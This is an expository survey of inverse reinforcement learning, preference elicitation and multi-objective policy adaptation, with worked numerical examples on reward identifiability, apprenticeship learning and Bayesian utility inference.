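# Inverse reinforcement learning, preference elicitation and policy adaptation to unknown preferences

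## Three ways to act on preferences that are not known

Inverse reinforcement learning, preference elicitation and policy adaptation are three approaches to deciding how a program should act for a person when nobody has told it what that person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning uses records of someone behaving well to infer the goal that would explain the behaviour. Preference elicitation asks the person questions. Policy adaptation trains the program in advance for every weighting of a fixed list of objectives, and finds the right weighting later. Preference elicitation comes from decision theory. The other two belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

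Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, motivate the problem with the example of a virtual assistant. Someone who wants an accurate weather report will put up with detailed answers and several follow-up questions, but someone who wants directions while driving will not. The assistant has to trade success against brevity, and the right balance depends on the user and the task.

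The assistant that Yang and colleagues built is a hotline for restaurants in Cambridge. It loses one point for each turn of the conversation and earns 20 for a successful call. The usual practice is to average the two numbers with equal weight and train on the result. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a thorough assistant succeeds in 95% of calls and needs 12 turns on average, while a brisk one succeeds in 70% and needs 5. The thorough assistant earns 19 points for success and loses 12 for length; the brisk one earns 14 and loses 5. The averages are 3.5 and 4.5, so training favours the brisk assistant, and every caller gets it. But a caller who puts 80% of the weight on success would score the thorough one at 12.8 and the brisk one at 10.2. Yang and colleagues note that raising the weight on success for everybody makes the assistant insensitive to annoying habits, such as repeating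 itself, provided the call succeeds in the end.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticise this practice more broadly in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. An engineer picks some weights, looks at the behaviour, and adjusts them until it seems acceptable. The engineer never sees most of the alternatives and ends up making a trade-off that someone else should make. The weights also have unpredictable effects, since doubling the reward for electricity output in a power system does not necessarily double the output.

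### The terms

The standard model of a task like the hotline is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) In the hotline, the state is the system's running record of the conversation, the actions are the things it can say, and the transitions depend on the caller's replies.

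A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function scores each step. The return is the discounted sum of those scores,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 20 on the tenth step counts for about 7.7. Reinforcement learning ordinarily looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A utility function scores whole outcomes, and a rational agent picks the option whose expected score is highest. A return also scores a whole course of events, but it adds up rewards from individual steps, whereas a utility function need not break up into steps. In the medical problem that Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) study in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, a single outcome might be an early prenatal test, a normal result and a healthy baby, and the patient assigns one number to the whole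 combination. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) argue for separating rewards from utility even in tasks with one objective, so that the environment supplies the rewards and a separate function gives what they are worth to the user.

A vector reward has one number per objective. In the hotline, each step yields a pair, one number for the turn and one for success, so a policy's expected return is also a pair. Unlike single numbers, such pairs can't always be ranked. The thorough assistant's (−12, 19) and the brisk assistant's (−5, 14) can't be, because each is better on one objective. As Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, no policy is best here without information about priorities.

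Preference weights are the simplest form of that information. They are non-negative numbers that sum to 1, one for each objective. Multiplying each entry of the vector reward by its weight and adding up gives a scalar reward, a single number per step, and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again. (Yang and colleagues write ω for the weights, call them a "preference", and use "utility" for the weighted sum.)

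Weights depend on the units of the rewards, though, so they don't measure importance alone. A caller with equal weights on the two objectives would accept up to 20 extra turns to guarantee success, since success adds 20 to the reward and each turn subtracts 1. If the designer had set the success reward at 10, the same caller would need a weight of 2/3 on success to express the same preference. A set of weights can therefore be interpreted only with its vector reward, which someone has to specify.

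### What each approach starts from

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define their problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The evidence is a set of demonstrations, which record the states and actions of someone acting on the preferences to be learned. The usual reason for learning the reward instead of just copying the behaviour, given in lecture slides from McGill University (2024), is the presupposition that a reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. However, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's own reward function, while acknowledging that they may never recover that function.

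In preference elicitation, as Boutilier (2002) sets it out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, the system knows which decisions it can make and how likely each is to lead to each outcome, but it does not know the user's utility function. It can ask questions, each of which takes time and mental effort, and at some point it must stop asking and decide. It does not need to learn the whole utility function, because the user's feelings about outcomes that cannot happen in the current case do not affect the decision.

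In policy adaptation, the agent has a vector reward and can practise in an environment, but does not know the weights. Yang and colleagues divide the work into two phases. In the learning phase, the agent learns an optimal policy for every possible weighting. Their algorithm, envelope Q-learning, does this with a single neural network. In the adaptation phase, the agent is given a particular task, and either a person states the weights or the agent has to infer them.

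| Approach | What the agent has | What it lacks | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations by an expert; often a model of the environment | The expert's reward function | A reward function that explains the demonstrations, or a policy about as good as the expert's |
| Preference elicitation | The possible decisions, the probabilities of their outcomes, and questions it may ask at a cost | The user's utility function | A series of questions, then a decision |
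| Policy adaptation | An environment to train in and a vector reward | The preference weights, during training and sometimes afterwards | A policy for every weighting, then the one that suits the user or task |

The case where a person states the weights has an older name, Roijers and colleagues' "unknown weights scenario". Their example is a public transport system that must trade travel time against pollution. The market price of pollution credits changes daily, and computing a new plan each day may be infeasible. So the planner computes in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every price, then looks up the price and uses the matching policy. The planner doesn't have to infer the price. Hidden weights are harder, because training for every weighting does not reveal which one applies.

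### The contrast drawn in 2019

Yang and colleagues describe their adaptation scheme as related to both inverse reinforcement learning and preference elicitation. Inverse reinforcement learning, they write, is "effective when the hidden preference is fixed and expert demonstrations are available", whereas they need policies that adapt across many different preferences without demonstrations. They group the 2001 work on Bayesian utility learning by Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit with inverse reinforcement learning. They do not say how their scheme differs from preference elicitation.

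The paper makes this claim in a couple of sentences about related work and does not test it experimentally. The claim is worth testing because it combines two distinctions that do not always coincide.

The 2019 method seems to differ from elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning mainly in the order of computation, because it prepares for all the weightings before it meets any user. It differs less in whose preferences vary. "Varying" could mean that one person's priorities change over time, as when a new government inherits a military purchasing plan, an example from Hayes and colleagues. It could also mean that different people have different but stable priorities. The hidden-weights experiments in the 2019 paper are of the second kind, since each new task has one set of weights that stays fixed while the agent looks for it. Elicitation has had that structure from the start. Chajewska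 and colleagues observe that a system must elicit utilities once for each user, and in Boutilier's model the utility function differs between users but never changes during the questioning. Inverse reinforcement learning also has extensions to multiple reward functions, according to the survey by Arora and Doshi (2018).

The absence of demonstrations is a firmer difference, but a method without them needs information from elsewhere. In the 2019 set-up, much of it comes from the designer, who has already listed the objectives and written a reward for each, so only a handful of weights remain unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning can make nearly the same assumption. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and those features play much the same role as the objectives in the 2019 set-up.

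Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, formalizes this resemblance. Suppose every step of a task gives one of three rewards, x₁, x₂ or x₃. We know which steps give the same reward, but not the rewards' values. For any policy, we can still compute the expected discounted number of times it receives each reward; call these n₁, n₂ and n₃. The policy's value is x₁n₁ + x₂n₂ + x₃n₃, a known vector of counts multiplied by unknown weights. This turns a problem with an unknown scalar reward into one with several objectives. If we also know the order of the rewards, a further step gives objectives on which more is always better, so the standard multi-objective methods apply. The result requires that the value of a course of events be a sum over its steps and that policies be compared by their expected value. Weng notes that inverse reinforcement learning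 makes the same assumptions.

The designer may not need to list the objectives either. *LEMUR* (2026) describes a system that learns both the objectives and policies that balance them from the conflicting preferences of several teachers. The system uses no demonstrations or rewards written in advance, so no row in the table above matches it exactly.

So the contrast holds for the textbook version of each approach, but it is much less clear that it reflects a difference in the problem itself. It is better to compare the methods by what evidence each needs about a person, how precisely that evidence can determine the person's weights, and what each method must repeat for each new person.

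### Three plans and one unknown weight

A small example makes these questions concrete. An agent can carry out one of three plans for a user. Each plan has a known return on two objectives: A yields (10, 0), B yields (7, 6) and C yields (2, 9). The user puts weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second. The plans' utilities are then

- A: 10w
- B: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w
- C: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

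C and B are equally good when 9 − 7w = 6 + w, which gives w = 3/8. B and A are equally good when 6 + w = 10w, which gives w = 2/3. So C is best for a user whose weight is below 3/8, B between 3/8 and 2/3, and A above 2/3.

The agent only needs to know which of three intervals w falls in. For example, it should act the same way whether w is 0.7 or 0.95. For the same reason, an observer can learn only which interval contains a person's weight from the option they choose. If the person chooses optimally and picks B, their weight could be anywhere between 3/8 and 2/3. This is a simple example of the ambiguity found throughout inverse reinforcement learning.

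Using a weighted sum assumes that the user's preferences are linear. A user might instead care only about whichever objective comes out worse, so that B is worth 6 to them, C is worth 2 and A is worth nothing. A coin toss between A and C yields (6, 4.5) on average, and the smaller of those numbers is 4.5. But any single toss is worth either 0 or 2 to this user, which averages to 1. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the two calculations by whether the user cares about the average result or about each result separately. A commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days and early on others, so they care about the average, while a commuter who is fined for each late arrival cares about every trip. With a weighted sum, the toss is worth 4.5 + 1.5w on either calculation, so there is no need to choose between them. That convenience is a large part of why linear weights are so common, but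 it is not evidence that people's preferences are linear.

An agent that knows nothing about w can always choose B, which is never more than 3 points worse than the best plan, whereas A can be 9 points worse and C can be 8. If users' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always choosing B earns 6.5 points on average, and giving each user their own best plan earns about 7.56. Demonstrations, questions and adaptation can therefore add at most about one point on average, and if the trouble they cause the user outweighs that gain, the agent should choose B.

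## Recovering a reward from an expert's behaviour

An agent that watched a user choose plan B could place the user's weight between 3/8 and 2/3. An expert who acts over many steps makes a choice in every state, and each choice rules out some of the rewards that might explain it. The question of which rewards remain is older than the term "inverse reinforcement learning". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether a cost function can be recovered from observing the policies that are optimal for it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* posed the question for Markov decision processes and gave three algorithms.

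### The rewards that fit a policy

In the easiest case, the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's action in every state. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive Ng and Russell's main result for this case in a few lines.

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so with N states it is a list R of N numbers. We relabel the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. P₁ is the N × N table of transition probabilities under action 1, where the entry in row i, column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j. Pₐ is the corresponding table for another action a.

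The value of a state is the expected return from there if the expert's policy continues. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

(I is the identity matrix, and the inverse always exists because γ is below 1.) Bellman's optimality condition holds that a policy is optimal exactly when no state offers a better action than the one the policy takes. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the expert does there, so only the next states matter. Action 1 must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as action a does: P₁V ≥ PₐV, in every row. Substituting for V gives

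(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The expert's policy is optimal for R if and only if R satisfies these inequalities. R is the observer's only unknown, and the inequalities are linear in R, so a computer can easily check or search the solutions.

Unfortunately, R = 0 is always a solution, since it makes the left side zero. If no state is worth anything, all behaviour is equally good, including the expert's. Any constant reward passes for the same reason. One could demand strict inequalities, so that the expert's policy is the only optimal one, but Skanda Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the 2000 paper, that this removes the zero vector and keeps vectors arbitrarily close to it. (Divide any solution by a million and it is still a solution.)

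### Choosing one reward from the set

Ng and Russell pick a reward from the set by two rules of thumb. They prefer rewards that make the expert's action clearly better than the next best one, and they prefer small rewards. The program maximises

Σₛ minₐ [(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to a cap on the size of each R(s). P₁(s) is the row of P₁ for state s, and the minimum runs over the actions that the expert does not take. The first sum is the margin. The second is a penalty with an adjustable strength λ, and it tends to leave most states with no reward at all, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Without the cap, the margin could grow for ever. The whole thing is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

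Here is about the smallest case there is. The expert stands in a start state with two exits and goes right, not left. Each exit leads to a state that nobody can leave. Let γ be 0.9 and let rewards lie between −1 and 1. Staying in the right-hand state for ever is worth R_right × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10R_right, and staying in the left-hand state is worth 10R_left. The margin in the start state is therefore 10(R_right − R_left). In the other two states the choice of action makes no difference and the margin is zero. So the program maximises

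10(R_right − R_left) − λ(|R_right| + |R_left| + |R_start|)

Raising R_right by one unit adds 10 to the objective and subtracts λ, and lowering R_left by one unit has the same effect. If λ is below 10, the optimal reward is +1 on the right, −1 on the left and 0 at the start. If λ is above 10, the optimal reward is zero everywhere, with no gradual shrinking in between. Zhu and colleagues derive the threshold for the general problem and suggest searching for a λ just below it, which yields the simplest non-trivial reward.

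The answer has the right sign, but its size comes from the cap. An expert for whom the right-hand state is worth 0.31 and the left-hand one 0.30 goes right just as reliably as an expert whose rewards are 1 and −1. Behaviour that is always optimal reveals the order of the two exits and nothing about the strength of the preference. (A Bayesian learner, like that of Chajewska and colleagues in 2001, would keep a probability for each candidate reward instead of picking one.)

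The rules of thumb can work rather well in larger problems. Zhu and colleagues ran the program on a 16 × 16 grid with a known reward and gave it the optimal policy. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 is a perfect match up to scale, and a random reward scores about 0). The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of the states. The other 6% are presumably ties, since the constraints require the expert's action to be among the best.

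The same authors also found a weakness that is relevant to the 2019 claim about fixed preferences. Their second expert is a snake in a video game that chases a series of rewards, each in a new place. No single nontrivial reward function makes the whole record optimal, so the program will probably return zero. They propose cutting the record at the moments when the goal changes and fitting a reward to each piece. In the example they supply those moments themselves, though they cite methods for detecting them.

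### Learning from recordings

An observer rarely knows what the expert would do in every state. Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only recordings of the expert, a simulator in which to try out other policies, and a reinforcement learning method that can find an optimal policy for any reward. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

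Each φ is a measurable property of the state, such as a car's speed, and the α's are the unknown weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy's value is too, and we can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the discounted total of each feature. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Estimate the feature totals for the expert from the recordings, and for a random policy from the simulator.
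2. Solve a linear program for the weights under which the expert's value exceeds the other policy's by the most.
3. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward and add it to the list of rivals.
4. Solve the linear program again, now adding up the expert's lead over all the rivals, and repeat.

If a rival policy outperforms the expert under a given set of weights, the program counts the deficit double. It still allows those weights, because the features may be too crude for any weights to make the expert optimal. Vaidyanath describes the stopping rule as continuing until one is "satisfied".

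### Matching the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng kept this general plan and gave it a stopping rule and a guarantee. Their central quantity is the feature expectations of a policy π, the expected discounted total of each feature:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

If the reward is w · φ(s), the value of policy π is w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations. Feature expectations therefore play the same role as the restaurant hotline's vector return.

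Their procedure estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the demonstrations. It starts with a list containing one random policy.

1. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, for which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
2. If t is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for those weights.
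4. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the list, and go back to step 1.

Suppose that the expert demonstrates B in the three-plan example and that the list starts with A. Keep the convention that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. B beats A by 6 − 9w, which is largest at w = 0. The best plan for w = 0 is C, so C joins the list. B beats C by 8w − 3. The smaller of the two margins is as large as possible where they are equal, at 6 − 9w = 8w − 3, which gives w = 9/17, or about 0.53, and a margin of about 1.24. The best plan for that weight is B itself. Once B is on the list no weight gives the expert a positive margin, and the loop stops. (Abbeel and Ng's own constraint, on the length of w, allows negative weights and changes the first guess, but the second has the same 9 : 8 ratio.)

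The user's true weight might be 0.4 or 0.65, and the loop has no way to tell. It doesn't have to. Suppose a policy π has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, and let w* be the expert's true weights, with length at most 1. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

If two drivers spend the same share of their time in each lane and hit the same number of cars, they score equally under any weighting of lanes and collisions. This holds for every w*, so the learner does not need to find the right one. The expert need not be optimal either, because the learner is compared with the expert rather than with the best possible performance.

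The loop returns a list of policies. For any weights, at least one of them does nearly as well as the expert, but which one depends on the weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest two ways to choose. A person can look through the policies and pick an acceptable one, or the agent can compute the mixture of policies whose average feature expectations lie closest to μ_E and draw one policy from it at random at the start of each run. The second option relies heavily on linearity. A random mixture could disappoint a user who cares only about the worse of two objectives, just as the coin toss between A and C did.

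Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. With two features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on returns that can reach 10, and 95% confidence, that comes to about 1,750 demonstrations. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a huge environment with few features is no harder than a small one.

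### Gridworlds and driving styles

In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, the apprenticeship algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than copying the expert did. Each grid had 128 × 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. About one region in ten carried a reward, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. One took the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and a random action elsewhere. The other two used the expert's action frequencies in each region. The apprenticeship algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. The two region-based methods never did, because the best action differs between cells of the same region. When Abbeel and Ng specified which regions carried rewards, but not how much, their algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations, which gives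 some indication of how much a designer contributes by choosing the right features.

The second experiment was a simulated motorway. The learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and could steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each recording. The authors then picked a policy by inspection.

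| Style | Share of time in collision: expert | Share of time in collision: learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
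| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner "qualitatively" reproduced every driving style, and the collision figures support this. The match was looser elsewhere, with the nasty expert spending 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learner 32%. Nobody could compare the results with a true reward, because the drivers never specified one. The learned weights mostly make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. The weight on hitting other cars was slightly positive for the driver who ignored them, which looks like a by-product of the fit rather than a preference for collisions.

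Each style had its own demonstration and its own run, so five styles took five recordings and 150 rounds of reinforcement learning. A sixth would take another recording and, at the same setting, another 30 rounds. In this practical sense, Yang and colleagues were right that inverse reinforcement learning suits a fixed preference. But the limit comes more from the procedure than from the problem. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts each run from a random policy, but the sixth run could start with a list of the policies from the first five, because the margin calculation uses only the feature expectations of the policies on the list.

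### What a demonstration leaves open

The guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert acted. Suppose that plan B becomes unavailable and the agent must choose between A and C using the learned weight, 9/17. The max-margin rule chose the weight at which B beat A and C by the same margin, so A and C are equally good at that weight, and it cannot help the agent choose between them. Of two users who would both have demonstrated B, one with w = 0.4 would get 6.2 points from C and 4 from A, while one with w = 0.65 would get 6.5 from A and 4.45 from C.

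Tasks with many steps have another source of ambiguity. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that only two kinds of change to a reward function preserve the optimal policy in every environment. The first is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The second is potential-based shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) after discounting, and so on, so the terms cancel along any path until only −Φ(s₀) is left. Every policy gains or loses this same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

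A hypothetical delivery robot shows how this can cause problems. The robot earns 10 for reaching a depot, and γ is 0.9. The direct route takes two moves, through a door to a halfway point and then to the depot, and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A detour takes four moves and is worth 7.29. If Φ is 5 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere, going through the door earns 4.5 and the last move earns 10 − 5 = 5. The direct route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 and the detour 7.29, so an observer who sees the robot take the direct route cannot tell which of the two rewards it has.

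Suppose the door then jams, so that pushing on it leaves the robot where it was. Under the true reward, the robot should take the detour. If the observer recorded the shaped reward as "4.5 for pushing on the door from the start", a robot trained on it can collect 4.5 × 10 = 45 by pushing for ever. If the observer instead recorded it as "4.5 for arriving at the halfway point, minus 5 for leaving", the robot would take the detour. The two descriptions were equivalent while the door worked.

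It might seem that the trouble lies in how little a perfect expert reveals. Much of the later theory therefore assumes an expert who is slightly random in a particular way. On top of the reward, the expert receives a bonus for unpredictability (its "entropy"), with strength τ. The best policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Choice frequencies now reveal how strong a preference is. With τ = 1, the expert whose two exits led to rewards of 0.31 and 0.30 would go right about 52% of the time, and the one with rewards of 1 and −1 would almost never go left. (Experts who err in less convenient ways come later.)

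Even this expert does not reveal the whole reward. Cao and colleagues proved that for any function v whatsoever on the states there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the frequency with which the expert takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the transition probability, and the sum runs over the next states s′. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 unknown rewards, but the frequencies in each state sum to 1, so they supply only 300 independent numbers. This leaves one number per state undetermined. The frequencies do not determine how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much lies in the future, and more data from the same environment does not help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions,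 and adds that rewards in situations the expert never reaches are also undetermined.

### Several environments and several discount factors

Additional assumptions can close the gap. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state rules out the shaped reward in the robot example, which gives 4.5 for one action at the start and nothing for another. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition on the transition probabilities under which this assumption fixes the reward up to a constant. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices face the same problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they often take the discount factor as known and add one restriction per state, which leaves as many unknown rewards as there are independent choice frequencies. The estimated rewards are still only as reliable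 as these restrictions.

The alternative is to observe a second expert. Cao and colleagues showed that two experts who share a reward but have different discount factors, or who act in sufficiently different environments, together determine the reward up to an added constant. Suppose the robot example has a second, less patient expert with γ = 0.5. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the direct way is worth 5 to this expert under the true reward and 7 under the shaped one, while the detour is worth 1.25 under both. The two rewards therefore predict different choice frequencies, but the difference must be large enough to measure. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can produce large errors in the reward.

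A strictly optimal expert reveals less about the reward in each environment, but a learner who can choose the environments can make up for much of that. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that a learner who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as fully as theory permits, which for rewards on states means up to scale and an added constant. The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. They also consider a learner restricted to a given list of environments. Always choosing the most informative one next is then optimal up to logarithmic factors, though a poor list may still leave much of the reward undetermined.

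The result depends on what the observer knows about the experts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the experts' discount factors are also unknown. In a toy problem with two experts, for every pair of discount factors tested, exactly one reward (up to a constant) reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks, so a reward could be unique for its discount factors and still be wrong. With the full set of experts in each test problem, only the true discount factors fitted the experts' behaviour.

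Adding environments does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity, because some reveal much more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same features and different layouts. Teaching in the first grid yields a reward that works in both, but teaching in the second, even with unlimited feedback, leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides a test, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether a given set of experts determines the reward. It also gives conditions under which the experts' data suffice to train an optimal agent for a new environment, which is often the goal, even when the reward remains ambiguous.

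*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) turns these findings into a procedure for settings where the environment is easy to change but demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory can change the mass or friction of an object in moments, while every demonstration takes a skilled operator. The learner first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests them wherever optimal behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantees assume known features, a linear reward and a known degree of randomness in the expert's behaviour. If the assumed degree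 of randomness is wrong, there is an additional error.

A learner of this kind is close to asking the user questions, which the user answers by acting. For example, if the learner removes plan B and observes whether the user picks A or C, it can tell whether the weight is above or below 9/17.

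## Bayesian learning of a utility function from observed decisions

An agent can keep the whole range of weights from 3/8 to 2/3, assign a probability to each part of it, and calculate how likely the user is to prefer each plan, rather than settle on a single weight such as 9/17. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) take this approach in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*. Their learner starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions (the prior), removes those that cannot explain what the person did, and uses what remains (the posterior) to predict what the person will do next.

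The setting is a decision tree in which the person chooses at some branching points, chance decides at others, and every path ends in an outcome. The observer knows the tree and the probability of each chance event, but not the person's utilities, and assumes that the person maximises expected utility. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of "subutilities", where the weights are known and the subutilities have to be learned. In the three-plan example the weights are unknown instead, but the mathematics is the same because each term in the sum is still a known number multiplied by an unknown one.

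### From choices to a posterior

Suppose that a patient with a knee injury can have an operation, with an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of a permanent limp, or physiotherapy, which is certain to give a partial recovery. (The figures are invented.) If the patient chooses the operation, then

0.8 u(full) + 0.2 u(limp) ≥ u(partial)

This inequality is linear in the three unknown utilities. A third treatment would add another inequality, as would each later choice. The utility functions that satisfy all the inequalities form a region with flat sides, called the feasible region.

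Utility functions that assign everything the same value satisfy every such inequality, as the zero reward did in Ng and Russell's work. A continuous prior gives these functions probability zero, so the learner needs no rule to exclude them. Functions that assign everything almost the same value remain possible, but only with as much probability as the prior gave them.

Updating the prior is simple because a perfectly rational person makes no mistakes. Apart from ties, each candidate utility function either predicts the observed choice with certainty or rules it out. The learner deletes the candidates that ruled out the choice and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1.

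In the three-plan example, let the prior on w be uniform between 0 and 1. If the user chooses B, the posterior is uniform between 3/8 and 2/3, with mean 25/48, or about 0.52. The simplest way to sample from it is to draw weights from the prior and discard those for which B is not the best plan, which keeps about 29% of the draws. With many unknowns and many observed choices, this method would keep almost none, so practical samplers usually start from one permitted utility function and move randomly to others nearby.

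To predict a later choice, the observer solves the new problem for a utility function sampled from the posterior. If the only options are A and C, the user prefers A when w is above 9/17. That range holds 8/17 of the posterior, so the observer should give A a probability of 47% and C a probability of 53%. An observer who kept only the posterior mean would predict C with certainty.

When the agent chooses for the user, it needs only the mean of w, because expected utility is linear in w. Plan A is worth 5.21 on average and plan C 5.35, so the agent should pick C. But the mean does not show how much the agent could gain by learning more about w. An agent that knew w exactly would score about 5.90 on average, so the gain is at most 0.55 points. That is more than half the maximum gain possible when all three plans were available and the agent knew nothing about w.

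The choice of prior can change the agent's decision. Suppose the prior density is 2w instead of flat, because most users care about the first objective. After the same choice of B, the mean is about 0.534, just above 9/17, so the agent should now pick A. Watching the user choose between A and C would settle whether A is the right pick, but watching them choose B again would not.

A good prior can come from other people's utilities, as in the prenatal-testing work. Without one, the learner needs another rule for picking a point. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a student project at Aalborg University, describes a method called FLUF that builds the same feasible region as the 2001 method but picks the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside it. With one unknown weight, the sphere is the feasible interval, and its centre is again 25/48.

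### Decisions the observer never sees

The inequality for the knee operation was easy to write because the patient had nothing more to decide. Many choices are valuable for the further choices they open up, and the observer may not see those. Suppose someone turns down a job worth s to take a course, after which they can enter one of two careers, worth x and y. The observer sees them enrol and nothing else. A rational person will enter the better career, so enrolling implies

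max(x, y) ≥ s

This condition holds if x ≥ s or if y ≥ s, so it is not a linear inequality, and the region that satisfies it may not be convex. The observer could handle the two cases separately, but a tree with 20 unseen decisions, each with two options, could have about a million cases.

Chajewska and colleagues restore linearity by using bounds, a method Hansen and colleagues explain in detail. For the option the person chose, the observer computes an upper bound on expected utility by giving each unknown utility the largest coefficient it could have under any later decisions. In the example, x has coefficient 1 if the person later picks the first career and 0 otherwise, so the bound uses 1, and likewise for y. The bound is therefore x + y, which is never less than max(x, y) as long as utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each rejected option, the observer computes a lower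 bound using the smallest coefficients. The constraint requires the chosen option's upper bound to be at least as large as each rejected option's lower bound. This constraint is linear and never excludes the person's true utility function.

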